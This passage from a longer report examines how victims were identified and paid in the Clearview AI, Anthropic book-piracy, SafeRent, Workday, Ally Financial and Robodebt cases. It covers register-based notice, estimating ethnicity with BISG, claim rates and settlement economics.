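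All eight original named plaintiffs had refused the settlement, and the lead law firm, Loevy & Loevy, replaced them with four people who accepted it. The firm attributed the refusals to strategic disagreements with the original plaintiffs' lawyers, some of whom would have preferred to bankrupt Clearview or pursue its customers. Hamilton called the replacement a potential "red flag" and told the trial court to examine it if the parties settle again.

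The ruling may not bring the nationwide group much more money, because its new lawyer will have a weak claim to bargain with and another set of lawyers may add to the costs. But people with one share have the least to gain from a payment and perhaps the most from a right to leave the database. Unlike the lawyers for the whole class, a lawyer who represents only them has a reason to ask for that right.

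### Fines that Clearview did not pay

European regulators also fined Clearview without needing a class or a list of victims. They found that it had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, by processing Europeans' faces without a legal basis. Italy and Greece each fined it €20 million in 2022, according to PPC Land, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. France also fined Clearview and later penalized it again for not complying with the French regulator's order, according to Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*.

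The fines came to roughly €100 million ($117 million), more than twice the estimated value of the American class's stake. But an investigation by the newsrooms Solomon and IrpiMedia found that Clearview had not paid "a single euro" (Solomon, 2025). The privacy group noyb said in October 2025 that the company "simply ignores" the regulators (quoted in Daily Research News). Clearview is based in the United States and, at least according to the Greek decision, offers no services in the EU, so European authorities have little to seize.

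Noyb has therefore targeted Clearview's executives with a criminal complaint in Austria, where, The Star reports, they could face personal liability and even prison. In Britain, Clearview was still contesting its fine in October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that an order to delete data could end its business. If so, such an order would be a much stronger deterrent than the fines, but a regulator would still have to enforce it across a border.

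Collecting the fines might not have helped the American victims, because the money would have gone to public authorities and reduced the value of the company in which the class was to hold a stake.

### The case after the ruling

The Seventh Circuit sent the case back to Coleman's court, and no new settlement had become public by early December 2026. The parties may negotiate a completely different deal. If they choose a similar one, the nationwide group will need its own representative and lawyer, and the judge will have to estimate what the revenue option is worth. The parties will also need to set new dates for that option, because it counted revenue starting from the approval that the appeals court has vacated. Clearview's lawyer told the court that the company had been setting money aside since that approval, but it is unclear whether it still does.

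Clearview's potential liability on the Illinois claims has meanwhile fallen. The state amended BIPA in 2024 so that a person can recover only once when a company repeatedly collects the same biometric data in the same way. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the Seventh Circuit applied this limit to pending cases in April 2026. The limit matters because Clearview may have scanned dozens of pictures of the same face. But paying each Illinois victim $1,000 just once could still cost more than Clearview is worth, so bankruptcy remains a risk.

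Other plaintiffs may collect from Clearview before the nationwide class does. Biometric Update reports that a separate lawsuit against the company in Alameda County, California, is due for a jury trial on March 1, 2027. A large award in that case could leave less for the class, or push Clearview into the bankruptcy that the settlement was meant to avoid.

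## The Anthropic book settlement: victims found through a register

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, had downloaded millions of pirated books. A published book usually carries a number that can be used to find its publisher and often an official record of its copyright owner, whereas Clearview's billions of face images came without names. Lawyers used the books' numbers to trace the owners of almost half a million books, and owners claimed money for 91.3% of them. The method worked partly because the class action left out books that were hard to trace.

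### The claim and the fund

The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had copied books from two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, a guide from the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, dates the downloads to June 2021 and July 2022.

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its AI on books it had bought and scanned, because this was fair use, which does not require the copyright owner's permission. He ruled that fair use did not excuse the pirated copies and set a trial for December, but the two sides settled in August. The settlement therefore pays for the piracy and not for AI training. Anthropic stated that none of its commercially released language models was trained on either pirated collection.

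Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion plus interest into a common fund, none of which can return to the company. The sum covered up to 500,000 works. Anthropic would have owed another $3,000 for each work beyond that, but the final list had 482,460. Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. In return, the owners of listed works gave up their claims over past downloading and copying. They can still sue over what Anthropic's models produce and over anything the company has done since August 25, 2025.

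The payment is large mainly because copyright law provides statutory damages of $200 to $150,000 per work. Without them, Alsup pointed out, a jury might have awarded as little as "$1 or $5 or $10" per book, because Anthropic could have bought a used copy legally. The loss on each book could therefore have been as small as the losses in many consumer cases.

### From pirated files to postal addresses

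Anthropic had no list of the owners and opposed the class action partly for that reason. In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), the class's lawyers, Nelson, Salinas, Nath and colleagues, report that they and their experts spent thousands of hours matching data from different sources.

1. They looked for each book's ISBN, the standard number for published books, or its ASIN, Amazon's equivalent. Data attached to the pirated files helped to identify these numbers.
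2. They matched the numbers to registrations at the US Copyright Office. If an owner registers a book within five years of publication, courts presume that the facts in the certificate are correct, including the names of the author and owner.
3. They checked that the owner had registered the book before Anthropic downloaded it, or within three months of publication. Otherwise the owner could not seek statutory damages.
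4. They gave Anthropic a draft of the list. The company could have added about 17,500 works at no extra cost and been released from claims over those too, but it did not.
5. The administrator, JND, collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, authors' groups, the Copyright Office, the ISBN agency Bowker, Amazon and web searches.
6. JND sent 419,985 letters and 293,515 emails, followed by reminders. It also used the claim forms to find further owners of the same book and notify them.

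Anthropic added no works to the list, although it would have gained from each addition. This is fairly good evidence that the list was complete for books that met the criteria, but it is not evidence about books that did not meet them.

The table shows how many works and people remained at each stage. The figures for claims come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California and Reuters' *Thousands of authors seek share of Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026).

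| Stage | Works | Share of listed works | People and companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the final list | 482,460 | 100% | Unknown |
| JND had an address | 482,374 | 99.98% | 594,945 |
| Notice sent and not returned | 480,114 | 99.5% | 506,194 |
| Claimed by April 16, 2026 | 440,490 | 91.3% | Nearly 120,000 |

Notice apparently reached at least one potential owner of 99.5% of the books, and about 85% of all potential owners. Old addresses were a common problem, and about one letter in six came back. A book with both an author and a publisher still had a good chance of being claimed if only one of them got the letter.

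JND's work will cost an estimated $15 million, which is 1% of the fund, or about $25 for each person or company whose address it had. The full cost of finding the owners is higher, because the lawyers' own bill includes their matching work. Spending $25 per person makes sense when a book brings in $3,000, but it wouldn't in the Google location case, where the average share was 25 cents.

### Why 91.3% of works is not 91.3% of people

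Claims rates are usually a share of the people notified, and the FTC's median was 9%. The 91% rate in the Anthropic settlement is a share of works, and one claim can cover hundreds of works. The nearly 120,000 claimants were about 24% of the people and companies that JND notified. Some of those notified may have owned no rights, so the rate among owners could be higher, but it was probably far below 91%.

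On March 19, 2026, 11 days before the deadline, JND had received 99,450 claims for 264,809 works, or under three works per claim. By mid-April there were about 20,000 more claims and 175,681 more works, or more than eight new works per new claim. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) mentions the Guild's "aggressive push" to remind authors before the deadline. That may well have helped, but given the jump in works per claim, publishers with long lists of books seem to have filed late too. Nelson and colleagues had said in March that they still expected claims from some of the largest class members.

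Owners who did not claim may still get money. If either the author or the publisher files for a book, the other also receives a share, provided that the administrator has identified them. This is a sensible use of the register, because one organized owner can trigger payment for others who missed or ignored the letter. The proportion of owners who get paid should therefore be higher than 24%, but nobody has published the figure.

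The owners of some 40,000 listed works neither claimed nor left the class. They get nothing and have lost their claims over the downloads, and their share of the fund goes to the owners who claimed. According to the Authors Guild, each claimed work would have earned about $4,876 if claims had stopped at the March level. The Guild's reminders thus reduced the payment to its own early claimants by well over $1,000 per book, a loss shared with their publishers, but led to many more owners being paid.

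### Why so many owners claimed

Whitford (2026), in *‘Historic’ claim rate for US Anthropic settlement a credit to reach, size*, attributes the high claim rate to outreach, the prospect of large payments and writers' strong interest in being paid for their part in the AI boom. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about scams, gives similar reasons and adds heavy publicity.

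The size of the payment probably mattered too. The FTC found no significant link between payment size and claims, but it suspected that many people never learned the amount. Authors in this settlement very likely knew the amount, because it was in the news for months.

The register made claiming easier too. An owner could type a title into the settlement website and see whether it was on the list. But Siri users had to swear that they had been recorded, which they might never have noticed. A list of titles also makes fraud harder, because a false claimant has to name a real book and may face a claim from its real owner. In September 2026, the administrator told all claimants who else had claimed their titles and what share each of those people wanted.

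Writers and publishers were also unusually well organized, with guilds, agents, trade magazines and legal departments. The lawyers also ran a telephone line for questions. Most victims of an AI system, such as people rejected for a flat by an automated system, have no similar support.

These factors all occurred together, so their individual contributions cannot be separated. Publicity alone seems unlikely to explain the result, because advertising in the Thomson Reuters case reached most of the class, but only about 0.3% received money.

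### Books that the list left out

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*, puts the number of books allegedly downloaded at more than seven million. The 482,460 works on the list are about 7% of that. Their share of distinct titles is probably higher, because pirate libraries often contain several copies or editions of the same book. No exact count seems to be public, but the settlement probably left out most of the downloaded books.

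The exclusion follows from the class definition, which covers only books with an ISBN or ASIN and a timely registration. Alsup accepted these limits because they let the lawyers identify the books, use the registration certificates as evidence and seek statutory damages for every work. The class members could be found because the definition had excluded most other victims. The claims rate for listed books was high, at 91.3%, but if only one in ten downloaded books was listed, owners claimed for about 9% of all downloaded books.

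Owners of the other books released no claims and can still sue. The value of that right depends on why the book was left out. Someone who never registered a book cannot get statutory damages for the downloads and would have to prove an actual loss or a share of Anthropic's profits. If the loss is the price of one copy, a lawyer is unlikely to take the case. An owner who registered a book six years after publication, but before Anthropic downloaded it, missed the five-year limit for the class. That owner can still seek statutory damages but has more to prove.

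Some authors lost their place in the settlement because their publishers failed to register their books. Many contracts require the publisher to do this, and the Authors Guild advises that authors with such contracts may have a claim for breach. It also reports that Macmillan has offered to pay its authors what they lost through its mistake, and the Guild hopes other publishers will do the same.

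Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026) reports that an author whose several books shared one group registration complained to the judge that the list counted each registration number as a single work, however many books it covered.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had taken over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and rejected all requests to widen the list, including several from Italian publishers. She reasoned that the settlement did not affect works outside the list, and that people outside the class have no right to object to it. This is standard law, but it means that victims left out by a narrow class definition lose both the payment and the chance to object to the definition.

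Including unregistered books would also have caused problems. Their owners had much weaker claims, so equal payments would have been unfair to the owners of registered books, and unequal payments would have required separate representatives, as the Clearview ruling later showed. A lawyer representing only the owners of unregistered books might have avoided the conflict by negotiating a smaller fund for them. But Anthropic would have had little reason to agree, because most of these owners could not afford to sue.

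The definition made the piracy cheaper for Anthropic than the $3,000 figure suggests, since $1.5 billion spread over seven million downloads is about $214 each. Anthropic may still have to pay some of the remaining claims. Faisal reports that in November 2026 another group of authors sued Anthropic and five other AI companies over the same pirate libraries. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* reproduces an email in which the firm ClaimsHero told authors that more than 1,000 authors and publishers had signed up for possible lawsuits seeking up to $150,000 per work from each defendant. Only 350 owners validly left the Anthropic class by the deadline, so many of those who signed up probably hope to sue other companies.

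### Facebook accounts as a register

Few of the things that AI systems harm have an ISBN, but many AI services require an account, which can also help identify victims. Facebook's $650 million settlement is the best-known example. Users in Illinois accused the company of breaking BIPA, the law at issue in the Clearview case, by scanning faces in uploaded photographs without consent. Unlike Clearview, Facebook could contact its users directly.

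About 22% of the Facebook class claimed when offered more than $300 each. That is surprisingly close to the 24% of notified people and companies that claimed from Anthropic, although the first rate is a share of the whole class and the second is a share of only those who received a notice. Authors also had less need to file if their publisher had already done so. Still, the comparison suggests that people did not claim from Anthropic at an exceptional rate, even with ten times as much money per claim. Much of the settlement's success came from letting one claim count for everyone who owned the book.

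Facebook users had no equivalent of a publisher who could claim on their behalf, so 78% of the class went unpaid even though the company had a way to contact them. Accounts are more useful for notifying people than for paying them. They may not show where a user lived at the time or where to send a check, and an old email address may no longer work.

Both settlements were also far below the maximum possible damages. Some authors objected that statutory damages could have reached $150,000 per work. Martínez-Olguín answered by quoting a warning from the 2021 ruling that approved the Facebook deal: "a multi-billion dollar verdict could create its own major risk for the class". Courts may find that such a large verdict violates the defendant's right to due process. A fixed sum per victim makes a case worth bringing, but when there are millions of victims, the total can become too large for a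 court to enforce in full.

### Fees, payments and disputes since July 2026

The lawyers first asked for 20% of the Anthropic fund and then for 12.5%, or $187.5 million. Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded $101,561,111, just under 6.8%, because she thought a percentage-based fee would give them a windfall for the hours they had worked. Compared with the 12.5% request, her award left about $195 more for each claimed work. She also held back a tenth of the fee until the lawyers account for how the money was distributed, which gives them a reason to make sure the payments are completed.

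After fees, awards and expected costs, about $1.378 billion remains, or $3,127 for each claimed work before interest. This is slightly more than the $3,109 each listed work would have received if the whole fund had been divided equally, because the money for unclaimed works more than covered these deductions.

The deadline for appeals in *Bartz v Anthropic* was August 19, according to Pawlak (2026). Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports an appeal by two law firms that received no share of the attorneys' fees. No appeal over the payments to owners had been reported by early December. The first payments went out in the week of November 23, at $2,203.56 for each undisputed work, about 70% of the total. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its last deposit. That deposit was originally due in September 2027, but Anthropic's stock market listing on November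 19 moved it up to about December 19.

For most books still in print, the author and publisher split the payment equally by default, so the author's part of the first payment is about $1,100. Writers who never owned the copyright get money only if the owner chooses to share it. Faisal cites a Seattle Times report that Wizards of the Coast is giving its share, about $1.2 million, to the writers of about 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books.

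The register is least useful for dividing the money between owners. A certificate from 1998 may name a publisher whose rights have since returned to the author, and it does not show what the contract says about compensation for piracy. The Authors Guild has warned that many publishers are contesting authors' shares in out-of-print books, according to Faisal. Textbooks have no default split, so their authors must rely on contracts that often do not cover the question. In October the Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the judge that the dispute process was confusing, faulty and biased toward publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026).

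The first payment excluded disputed works, but according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website, they will be included in a later round. If the owners cannot agree, Theodore Cheng, a court-appointed special master, will decide, and nobody can appeal his decision.

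## Tenant, job and loan scoring: estimating who was discriminated against

A company that scores tenants, job applicants or borrowers usually has a list of those people and their addresses, whereas the lawyers in the Anthropic case started with a list of books and had to search for the owners. But the company's list often doesn't show who belonged to the group that the system treated worse, because many of these companies don't record race or disability. In a car-loan case that did not involve AI, US regulators dealt with this gap by estimating borrowers' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses.

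### Why rejected applicants seldom know

In the spring of 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, learned by email that a "third-party service" had denied her tenancy, according to Fortune (2024). Many rejected applicants never learn that an outside company was involved. But even Louis couldn't see how the software scored anyone else, and discrimination becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of results.

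The company may be unable to make that comparison either. US law generally forbids lenders to ask applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The ban makes it harder for a lender to discriminate on purpose, but it also removes the data that would reveal discrimination. Home mortgage lenders are an exception and do collect this information.

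### SafeRent: who could claim, and how

Louis became a lead plaintiff in a class action against SafeRent Solutions. The company's software gives each rental applicant a three-digit score, compares it with a threshold the landlord chooses, and recommends accepting, conditionally accepting or declining the applicant. The plaintiffs' law firm, Cohen Milstein, sets out the complaint in *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*. The score ignored housing vouchers, although public authorities pay on average more than 73% of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. It also drew on credit history, and the median credit score is 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

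The plaintiffs accused SafeRent of disparate impact, meaning that a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results even if nobody intended them. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims proceed, although SafeRent is not a landlord. The company then settled for $2.275 million without admitting fault.

SafeRent's logs made it possible to contact the victims. The *Order Certifying the Classes for Settlement Purposes* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) required the company to hand over the names and any available contact details of all Massachusetts applicants for whom it had recommended "decline" or "accept with conditions" since May 25, 2020. The list was broader than the settlement, which covered only people who used vouchers and were refused housing because of their score.

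The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) required claimants to send proof of their voucher, or to swear that they had held one and let the administrator check with the housing agency. Voucher holders of any race could claim for refusals since May 2021, so race decided eligibility only for refusals in the year before that. No agency could confirm race in the same way, so claimants refused in that earlier year declared under penalty of perjury that they identified as Black or Hispanic. When Kelley gave final approval in November 2024, she found that the checks had restricted payment to people who held vouchers (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024)).

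Of the $2.275 million, $1.175 million went into a fund for payments to claimants, administrative costs and awards of up to $10,000 for each of the two named plaintiffs. The lawyers received almost $1.1 million, according to Law360's *Louis et al v. SAFERENT SOLUTIONS, LLC et al*. That is nearly half of the total, a far larger share than in the Google or Anthropic cases.

The lawyers also won non-monetary changes. For five years, a landlord who wants SafeRent's standard score must certify that the applicant does not currently have a voucher. Without that certification, SafeRent may supply only the underlying information, unless an outside body such as the National Fair Housing Alliance has found a score valid for voucher holders. These changes help future applicants who will never file a claim, but SafeRent doesn't have to investigate whether the landlord's certification is true.

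### Mobley v. Workday: inviting millions of applicants

Many employers take job applications through software from Workday. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its AI recommendation system discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs, all over 40, say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were rejected almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. No court has yet decided whether the system discriminated.

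In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) describes as potentially covering millions of people. In a collective action, unlike a class action, people take part only if they sign up. Those who do nothing keep their right to sue but get nothing from the case. The problem of low claims rates therefore arises at the start of the lawsuit, before applicants know whether there will be any money, instead of at the end.

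The court's decision is preliminary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the standard at this stage is low and that employers usually ask the court to break up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence.

The collective consists of people aged 40 or over to whom the system denied a recommendation, but applicants can't know whether it did. The notice therefore addressed everyone in that age group who had applied through the platform since September 24, 2020, according to the copy Rocha posted on a petition website in January (*Workday Collective Action Lawsuit*, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers also advertised the case in a press release (Wiggins Childs, *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*, 2026), but they published it on February 17, only 18 days before the deadline to join. No count of the people who joined appears to be public.

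The case was still in progress in mid-2026. Law360 reports that on May 27 the judge tentatively concluded that California's civil rights law applies to Workday. The court also ruled that attorney-client privilege allows Workday to withhold its bias-testing data. A company can therefore study whether its system treats groups differently without having to show the results to the people affected.

### Ally: estimating ethnicity from a name and an address

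Ally Financial, one of the largest US car lenders, bought loans that car dealers had arranged. It let dealers mark up the interest rate it had set for each borrower's risk, and paid them out of the markup. The CFPB and the Justice Department concluded that about 235,000 Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers had paid higher markups than white borrowers. In December 2013 Ally agreed to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties. It maintained that it had treated all customers fairly, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

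Ally had a complete list of borrowers and what each had paid, but no record of their ethnicity, so the CFPB estimated it using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB's 2014 paper gives the example of a person named Smith who lives in California.

1. Look up the surname in census data. Of all Americans named Smith, 73.35% are white and 22.22% are Black.
2. Find the share of each group's national population that lives in the same area. California is home to 7.91% of white adults and 6.03% of Black adults.
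3. Multiply the two figures for each group. This gives 0.0580 for white (0.7335 × 0.0791) and 0.0134 for Black (0.2222 × 0.0603).
4. Divide each result by the total for all six ethnic groups in the data, which is 0.0806. This Smith has a 72.0% chance of being white and a 16.6% chance of being Black.

In practice, the CFPB used the borrower's neighborhood where it could, which is much more informative about race than the state. Edgeworth Economics' *The Problems In CFPB Process For Identifying Race* (2016), a critique by a consultancy, explains that the bureau counted victims by adding up probabilities, so it didn't have to decide any individual borrower's race. A Ms. Smith in Washington, D.C. with a 20.4% chance of being Black added 0.204 to the number of Black borrowers.

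BISG assumes that, within an ethnic group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. Its estimates would be wrong if, for example, Black people named Jones were more concentrated in certain neighborhoods than other Black people. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes Greengard and Gelman's 2024 improvement, which uses voter files to measure how surnames and locations are related. McCartan and Fisher report that another addition to BISG cut errors by up to 84% in estimates of racial differences in party registration. This helps measure how much worse a system treated a group, but it doesn't show with certainty who belongs to the group.

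The CFPB tested BISG on 190,435 mortgage applicants who had reported their ethnicity. BISG's estimate of 11,516 Hispanic applicants was 4% above the reported number, but its estimate of 14,262 Black applicants was 20% above. One likely reason is that mortgage applicants are whiter than the general population, whose data the method relies on. These figures exclude 12% of the original sample, nearly all because their surnames were too rare for the census list.

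### Choosing whom to pay

An estimate of total losses can be roughly right even if many of the guesses about individuals are wrong, but compensation has to be paid to particular people. Suppose a lender's AI pricing tool overcharged every customer in one ethnic group by $200. The lender has 10,000 customers and no record of who belongs to the group. Based on names and addresses, 1,000 customers have a 90% chance of belonging to it, 2,000 have a 50% chance and 7,000 have a 10% chance. If those figures are accurate, the three bands contain 900, 1,000 and 700 victims, or 2,600 in all, who together lost $520,000.

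| Rule | People paid | Victims paid | Victims missed | Wrong payments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to everyone above 80% | 1,000 | 900 | 1,700 | 100 | $200,000 |
| $200 to everyone above 40% | 3,000 | 1,900 | 700 | 1,100 | $600,000 |
| $200 automatically above 80%; a form for the 50% band | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,200 | 100 | $300,000 |
| Everyone, in proportion to probability | 10,000 | 2,600 | 0 | 7,400 | $520,000 |

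If half of the victims in the middle band return the form and nobody lies, the third rule reaches 500 more victims than the high cut-off without adding wrong payments. It still misses nearly half of all victims.

Under the last rule, customers receive $180, $100 or $20, depending on their band. The lender pays exactly what it gained from the overcharges, which is the right amount for deterrence. As compensation the result is poor. No victim gets the full $200, those in the lowest band get a tenth of it, and 47% of the money goes to people who lost nothing. (A later section covers a British scheme that weights payments by the chance that radiation caused an illness. Here the doubt is about who belonged to the group.)

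In the CFPB's mortgage data, a cut-off of 80% would have missed 61% of the applicants who said they were Black, and 11% of its selections would have been wrong. Lowering the cut-off to 50% would have reduced the share missed to 40% but raised the share of wrong selections to 27%. The 80% cut-off did better for Hispanic applicants, missing 35%, because their surnames are more distinctive. It would have found only one of the 248 American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. A remedy based on this method would therefore leave out some groups almost entirely, and names and addresses are unlikely to reveal a disability.

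### Where Ally's $80 million went

The CFPB and the Justice Department disagreed about how much proof to ask for. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part II* (2016), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, quotes the CFPB's internal slides. The report is a partisan attack that the committee did not adopt, but the slides are useful evidence of what officials were weighing. Officials considered proportional payments, and noted that a cut-off would have to be as low as 30% to 40% to select as many people as the estimated number of victims. The Justice Department opposed paying anyone who had not confirmed their ethnicity in writing. CFPB staff calculated that if everybody above 50% had to return a form, only 36,000 to 143,000 people would get checks.

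The agencies settled on a mixture:

- **At least 95% likely to belong to one of the groups:** 201,212 people would be paid unless they declined. Fewer than 0.5% did.
- **Between 50% and 95%:** 218,457 people had to sign a form stating that they or a co-borrower belonged to one of the groups. About 48% returned it.
- **Below 50%:** borrowers had to come forward themselves. By December 2015 only 94 borrowers and co-borrowers had joined this way.

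The 48% response rate is more than five times the median claims rate in the FTC study, and the outreach was also unusual. In Kroll's *Administering Complex Government Enforcement Actions*, the administrator describes offering forms in seven languages, mailing 312,125 reminder postcards and making more than 435,000 calls to people who had not replied. The forms also stated a minimum payment, which many class action notices do not.

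Borrowers also had to have been "overcharged", which the CFPB defined as paying more than the average markup for white borrowers. About 301,000 borrowers and co-borrowers on some 235,000 loans qualified, according to the CFPB's *Harmed Ally borrowers have been sent $80 million in damages*. The $80 million averages about $340 per loan. The checks were due in January 2016, and Kroll reports that more than 95% of the money reached customers. Ally paid roughly another $38.9 million for loans made in 2014.

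The difficulty of identifying victims does not seem to have reduced what Ally paid. The settlement order put the extra cost at more than $300 for each of 100,000 loans to Black borrowers and more than $200 for each of 135,000 loans to Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander borrowers. This comes to at least $57 million, well below the $80 million Ally paid in damages. The regulators could calculate the total extra cost from group averages without knowing any individual borrower's ethnicity.

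### Did the money reach the wrong people?

Quartz's *The US is using a race-predicting algorithm to identify victims* reported that some white borrowers received checks for discrimination they had not experienced. Nobody has published a count, but the mortgage test allows a rough estimate. BISG gave 20,108 applicants less than a 10% chance of being white. It predicted that about 500 of them would be white, but 2,114, or 10.5%, said they were. If the same rate applied to Ally's automatic payments, about 21,000 people would have received money by mistake. The real number was probably lower, because Ally's cut-off was stricter and white borrowers with a Black or Hispanic co-borrower were eligible.

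Requiring a form from everyone would have prevented many of these mistakes. But if only 48% of the automatic group had replied, about 100,000 fewer people would have been paid, most of them from the groups in question. For payments of $100 to $520, the agencies' choice seems right. They could still have asked people who returned forms to make a declaration under penalty of perjury, as SafeRent's claimants had to. The agencies considered and rejected this, and CFPB staff had warned that it would reduce the response.

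Ally's $80 million was a common fund, so the wrong payments came out of the victims' share and cost the company nothing extra.

House Financial Services Committee Republican staff also criticized the test used to identify overcharged borrowers, and this objection is harder to answer. The test showed that a borrower had paid a high markup, but not that ethnicity was the reason. A borrower might pay more than the white average because of a weaker credit record, or accept a higher rate in return for a cheaper car. Many white borrowers also paid more than the white average. Comparing each borrower with similar customers of the same dealer would have been fairer, but many dealers probably sold too few cars to make that possible.

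A CFPB official told the committee's staff that the final count of 235,319 loans validated the method because it was so close to the original estimate. This is weak evidence, because the agencies chose the cut-offs and two-thirds of the people paid never had to confirm their ethnicity. Asking a random sample of recipients their ethnicity would have been a better test.

### Records that would let victims be found later

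SafeRent's applicants were reachable because the company had kept each person's name, score and recommendation. To find the victims of a scoring system years later, somebody would need to have kept:

- the applicant's name and at least two ways to contact them;
- the date, the version of the model and the information it used;
- the score, the cut-off that applied and the recommendation;
- what the landlord, employer or lender finally decided.

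The second item is the most valuable, because it can make guesses about ethnicity unnecessary. If the model and its inputs still exist, experts can correct the fault, score the old applications again and see whose result changes. In a case like SafeRent's, they could add the voucher to each file and identify the people who would then have passed. (A later section describes an Australian program in which the government's own records showed whom to repay.)

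Where the fault can't be isolated like this, estimating who was discriminated against still requires knowing who belongs to the group. Companies could ask applicants for their ethnicity or disability on a voluntary form and store the answers where the people and software making decisions can't see them. US law would have to change before lenders could do this for loans other than mortgages. Keeping such files for years is also risky, since a leak would expose sensitive facts about people the company had turned away.

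Recent state laws cover parts of this. California's regulations on automated decision systems in employment, which took effect on October 1, 2025, require employers to keep data from those systems for at least four years. An Illinois law that took effect on January 1, 2026 requires employers to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Four years may be too short. Someone who applied through Workday in September 2020 had until March 2026 to join the lawsuit, but under a four-year rule the record could have been deleted by late 2024 if the lawsuit had not required the company to keep it. A rejected applicant also can't tell from a notice of AI use whether the system favored other people.

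### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The US government is now much less likely to bring a case like Ally's. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal job discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that the commission's guidance on judging unequal results from hiring algorithms was later deleted.

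An executive order does not repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. The court let the Workday collective go ahead less than a month after the order. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under the laws on employment, age discrimination and housing. It is less certain that the credit law allows them. *Unsafe at Any Bureaucracy, Part III* (2017), a report by Republican staff of the House Financial Services Committee, argues that the credit law prohibits only intentional discrimination, because it lacks the wording about results that the Court relied on in the housing case.

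The same report raises the objection that leaving decisions to people's discretion is not a specific policy that can be blamed for unequal results, as a federal court in Texas held in 2016. This would have been a serious problem for the Ally case, because the markups came from thousands of separate decisions by dealers. It may be a smaller problem for AI, because a scoring model applies one written rule to everybody. Plaintiffs can point to that rule much more easily, provided they can get access to it.

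With federal agencies stepping back, private lawyers will have to bring most of these cases, and they start with less information. The CFPB could examine Ally's loan files before accusing the company, while Mobley started with only his own rejections.

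## Robodebt: repayment from the wrongdoer's own records

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, demanded money from welfare recipients on the basis of a faulty calculation. The government knew from its records whom it had charged and how much each person had paid, so it could send refunds without waiting for anyone to apply. SafeRent and Ally also had lists of the people they had scored or lent to, but somebody still had to work out which of them had lost money. Robodebt was simple automation without machine learning, but an AI system that logs its decisions and charges would leave records similar to the government's.

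### How averaging created false debts

People on Australian benefits report their income every fortnight, and their earnings in each fortnight affect their payment for it. From about July 2015, the government took people's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a longer period, and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the Federal Court judgment that approved the latest settlement, calls this "income averaging".

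Averaging goes wrong whenever someone's income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she is on benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The software counts A$1,000 of undeclared income in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. If the rules cut benefits by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it calculates an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing.

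She then had to explain the discrepancy. If she didn't provide enough information, the government treated the calculated sum as a debt and could take it from her later benefits, her tax refund or her bank account. Lawyers in one of the responsible departments had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be lawful, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected it as the basis for a debt. The scheme continued until November 2019.

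By then the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid A$751 million, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

### Refunds that needed no application

To collect a debt, the government had to assign it to a person, record how it had calculated the sum, and track every payment and deduction. It could use the same records to repay people, because it knew who had paid, and for most purposes their loss was the amount it had taken.

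Refunds began in July 2020, about eight months after the scheme ended. That November the government settled a class action, agreeing to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. A judge approved the settlement in June 2021. The A$112 million averaged less than A$300 for each person who had paid, and people did not have to register for a share. Even though payment was automatic, the money did not go out until 2022.

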